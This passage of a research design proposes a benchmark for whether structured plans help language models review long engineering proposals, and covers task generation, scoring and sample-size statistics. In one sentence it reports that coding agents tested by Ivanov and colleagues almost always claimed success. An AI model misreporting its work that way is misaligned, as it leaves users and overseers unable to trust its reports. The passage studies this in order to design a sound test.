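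The eight settings in the table, five prompt versions, four models and two levels of reasoning effort make 320 combinations, so running 155 tasks in each would take 49,600 reviews. Trying every chain length with every constraint count and every number of changes would take 167,400. Running 49,600 reviews is ambitious but not unreasonable. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) crossed format, persona and urgency in 27 conditions and ran 164 coding problems on five models in each, for 22,140 evaluations, though its tasks were much shorter.

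Researchers could cut the cost by first running a small pilot and dropping the settings where a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. The pilot would also measure how often each model succeeds unaided and how accurately it follows the same kind of structure when the review is easy. Both measurements are missing from the studies of stronger and weaker models.

### Writing the tasks and the plans

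A program should generate the tasks from a hidden record of an invented product, including its parts, figures, formulas, dependencies and changes of status. It would calculate the verdicts from this record and then write the documents. The products should vary (pumps, buoys and weather masts as well as river gauges), so that the result doesn't depend on one kind of equipment and no model can rely on memorized answers.

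The numbers should be chosen so that relying on a dead claim reverses a verdict, as it does in C1. Otherwise a model could use the old battery limit and still appear to be right. About half the constraints should fail, so that approving everything earns no more than half marks. It is a realistic worry that a model would approve everything, because the coding agents that Ivanov and colleagues tested almost always reported success.

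The people or programs that write the plans must not have access to the answers. The generator can write most of the plans from its hidden record, leaving out every calculated value and verdict. For example, a plan would include the step of comparing the inside temperature with the new battery's limit, but not the 58 °C.

But these plans would be unrealistically good, because they come from a perfect record. For 155 of the tasks, engineers should instead write the plan from the documents alone, without seeing the answers or any model's attempts. The mistakes they make should stay in, because anyone who writes a plan by hand could make mistakes too.

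### Running the models

The test should use text only, with no tools or files to open, because the harness can otherwise affect the results too much. On SkillsBench, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 with expert-written skills passed 61.2% of tasks in Claude Code but 53.1% in another harness, OpenHands. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, excludes agent tests from its scope because they raise further questions about reliability, harness design and the agent's sandbox.

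All versions should have the same token limit, set high enough that almost no answer reaches it. A structured prompt might still lead a model to reason for longer, so the researchers should record how many tokens each answer uses. They can then compare structure at medium effort with prose at high effort. If the scores and token counts are about the same, an engineer could get the benefit of structure by raising the effort setting instead of spending an hour writing entries.

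The record of every run should include the exact model version, effort setting, system prompt and date. The prose and structured versions should also run in mixed order over the same days. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o-mini's score with the short prompt varied by up to about 6 points between batches run at different times. If the prose version ran one week and the structured version the next, a drift of that size would obscure the effect this test is meant to measure.

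The four models could be the strongest model from each of two companies, a weaker model from the same family as one of those, and an open-weight model. Researchers can keep the files of the open-weight model and repeat the test on it years later.

### What to measure

In every version, the model would write its review freely and end with one line per constraint, giving the verdict and the two numbers it compared. For C1, the correct line is "58 °C against 55 °C, fail". Asking for more detail would impose structure on every version, including the bare task.

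Full success means every verdict and number in the review is right. With 200 constraints, the rate of full success may be close to zero for every version, so the researchers should also report the share of constraints judged correctly.

Reviewing a finished proposal involves few trade-offs, so in a second kind of task the model could choose a radio, a battery and a case from a catalogue. The program would count the constraints that the chosen parts meet and record whether they meet all of them.

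The two numbers also help locate the first error in the chain. A model that reports 55 °C against a limit of 55 °C has used the data sheet's 1.5 watts, and one that reports 58 °C against a limit of 60 °C has used the old battery limit. The generator can choose figures so that each single mistake produces a different result. Some answers with several mistakes will be impossible to trace from the two numbers, and the researchers would have to rely on whatever working the model shows.

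Plan compliance is harder to measure, because the formulas for coverage, order and fidelity need visible steps and much of frontier models' reasoning is hidden. The wrong plan gives another way to measure it. Suppose a model compares the temperature with 60 °C in 30% of reviews with the wrong plan and in 4% with the correct one. The mistake in the plan then accounts for about 26 of those 30 percentage points.

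Comparing the gain from the correct plan with the loss from the wrong one shows how the model used the structure. A model that does better with the correct plan and no worse with the wrong one is using the plan but checking it against the documents. If it does better with the correct plan and worse with the wrong one, it is relying on the plan too much. If neither plan makes a difference, the model is either not using the plan or already doing the same work on its own.

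### How many tasks the test needs

Each task appears in both prose and structured form. A task that the model gets right in both forms, or wrong in both, does not help show which form is better, so the evidence comes from the tasks it gets right in only one form. McNemar's test, the usual one for such pairs, checks whether these tasks split between the two forms more unevenly than chance would explain.

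Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives the number of tasks required, using a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987:

n = [ (1.960 × √d + 0.842 × √(d − g²)) ÷ g ]²

Here d is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, and g is the gain to detect. The 1.960 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of g if it exists.

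If the versions disagree on 20% of tasks, a gain of 5 points requires

n = [ (1.960 × 0.4472 + 0.842 × 0.4444) ÷ 0.05 ]² ≈ 626 tasks

About 125 of those tasks would have different results in the two versions, with about 78 solved only in the structured version and about 47 only in the prose version. Detecting a 10-point gain would require only about 155 tasks. If each version had its own set of tasks, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would require about 1,560 tasks per version.

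| Tasks on which the versions disagree | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 |
| 20% | 626 | 155 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 |
| 40% | 1,254 | 312 |

Taking a sample size meant for unpaired comparisons and adjusting it for the correlation between pairs can give too few tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, with three of five common formulas and tools, this shortcut gave about half the required sample size. In one example, it gave 515 tasks instead of 1,028.

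Nobody knows in advance how often the versions will disagree, and 20% may be too low. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers questions whose chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, where two runs of the same prompt would disagree a third of the time. The pilot should therefore run the prose version twice to measure how often disagreement occurs by chance.

The researchers can also correct the sample size partway through. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma. Partway through the trial, researchers count how many pairs disagree, without looking at which treatment did better, and recalculate the sample size. This doesn't raise the rate of false positives. In simulations, power stayed at about 84% whether the true disagreement rate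 was 17.5%, 20% or 30%. In the engineering test, if the paired results disagreed on 60 of the first 200 tasks, the target sample size would rise from 626 to 940 tasks.

#### Repeated runs and related tasks

Repeating a task provides less evidence than adding a new one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran each of its 36 tasks 13 times. Treating those repeats as separate tasks would have overstated the amount of evidence by a factor of 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure.

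Tasks that come from the same template have a similar problem. The number of tasks has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated. With ten tasks per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 626 tasks become about 1,190. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error three times as large. It is better to have many templates with a few tasks each.

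Repeating runs is still useful when tasks are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that in paired comparisons, results usually vary more between runs than between questions, and that averaging several runs reduces the variation between runs. If that variation accounts for three-quarters of the variance, running each of the 155 tasks with human-written plans five times would lower the smallest gain the test could reliably detect from 10 points to about 6. For generated tasks, the same computation is better used on new tasks, except for a subset run ten times each to check how consistent the verdicts are.

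Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) to reduce noise, because this can change the model's behaviour and even increase the variation between questions.

#### Showing that layout makes no difference

Failing to find a gain doesn't show that there is none, as the small studies of skill layout illustrated. The researchers should decide beforehand what size of difference is too small to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this. It also checks for false alarms by comparing two samples of the same model, which should show no difference. The earlier method it adapts also included comparisons with known effects, to check that real differences show up.

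Three points would be a reasonable limit here, since a gain of four or five could be worth having in a long review. If the true difference is zero and the versions disagree on 20% of tasks, an evaluation needs about 1,900 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 3 points. That is three times as many as it needs to detect a 5-point gain. The main comparison should therefore have about 1,900 tasks, and the other combinations can have 155.

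With hundreds of combinations, some will look significant by chance. The researchers should name structure against prose as the main comparison in advance, using one of the strongest models at high effort and a difficulty chosen from the pilot. For the other comparisons, they can use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies this correction to every comparison, not only those someone chooses to report.

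### Comparing the gain between two models

If better models need less structure, the gain from structure should be smaller for them. Testing this takes more tasks than measuring one model's gain, because the difference between two models' gains includes the random error in both. If the errors are independent and each model's versions disagree on 20% of tasks, the variance of the difference is twice that of a single gain.

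The number of tasks also depends on how the gains differ:

- If structure raises one model's score by 5 points and lowers the other's by 5, the difference is 10 points and about 310 tasks are enough.
- If it helps one model by 5 points and doesn't affect the other, the test needs about 1,250.
- If it helps one by 5 points and the other by 2.5, the test needs about 5,000.

The last case is the most plausible for two successive models from one company. With 626 tasks, the evaluation would have only about a 17% chance of detecting that difference.

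*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains the general problem using an experiment that splits people into two groups and gives half of each group a treatment. The difference between the groups' gains has twice the standard error of the average gain, so if that difference is also half as large as the average gain, detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people. In the last case above, the factor is 8 (about 5,000 tasks against 626) because the comparison is with one model's gain, not the average of both. The post adds that when a study has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference, the estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large. A striking change between two models in a small study is therefore reason for suspicion.

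Analysing all the settings together would help. The US standards agency NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate each factor's effect while accounting for differences in task difficulty. In data from 22 frontier models, these mixed models often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
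|---|---|---|
| Structure brings out unused ability | Structure beats both prose and uninformative markup, mostly where the model can do each step but often gets the review wrong | Structure is within 3 points of prose at all of those settings |
| Trained reasoning has made structure unnecessary | The strongest models do about equally well with the bare task, prose and structure, especially at high effort | At high effort, prose or structure beats the bare task by more than 3 points on reviews these models often get wrong |
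| The content of a plan matters and its form doesn't | Prose beats the bare task, while structure and uninformative markup do no better than prose | Structure beats prose by more than 3 points |

A result could count against more than one position. Suppose prose beats the bare task by 8 points and structure adds nothing further. The strongest models would evidently still benefit from help, contrary to the second position, but the layout of that help wouldn't matter, contrary to the first. Part of the first position would still hold. The documents already contained everything in the account, so the model must have been able to work it out but didn't.

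The difficulty settings test a narrower claim, that structure improves record-keeping but not reasoning. If so, the gain from structure should grow as more of the evidence changes status, and first errors should less often involve withdrawn figures. Lengthening the chain should have little effect on the gain if the evidence stays stable. If structure helps as much in a chain of 30 entries with only two changes as it does when many entries change, it must improve more than record-keeping.

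One version of the second position holds that structure does harm. If so, the model should score lower with structure than on the bare task, even when the plan is correct. Testing uninformative markup would help to explain such a result. If the model scored equally badly with it, clutter would be a more likely cause than any conflict with the model's own approach.

### Limits of the test

Generated reviews are tidier than real ones. Every dependency in them has a definite answer because a program invented it, whereas engineers on a real review may disagree about whether a chamber test applies to a new case. The structured version also closely resembles the hidden record from which the program wrote the documents, which could favour that version. The human-written plans reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the people who write them work from the same documents. A few dozen real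 reviews with known outcomes would be a useful check. A sample that small couldn't detect a 5-point gain, but it might show that a 20-point gain on generated reviews disappears on real ones.

The models tested may be out of date by the time the results are published, as they are in much of the existing research. Researchers could repeat the main comparison within days of a new model's release if they used automatic scoring, fixed the analysis beforehand, and kept some templates private to keep them out of training data. Each result would still apply only to the models tested, and it would take several releases to establish a trend.

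The most serious limitation is that models can write their own structure in their hidden reasoning, so equal scores for prose and structure wouldn't show that a model doesn't need a list. A low effort setting reduces this but doesn't reliably prevent it.

A sixth version could address part of the problem. The model would first write a structured account from the documents, and a fresh call would then receive that account in its prompt. This would avoid a failure seen on SkillsBench, where models often never opened the skills they had written. The two calls together should have the same token limit as a single call in the other versions. If this version did as well as the one with a supplied account, an engineer could let the model write the account. If it did worse, the first errors would show whether the model recorded the wrong status or recorded the right one but failed to use it.
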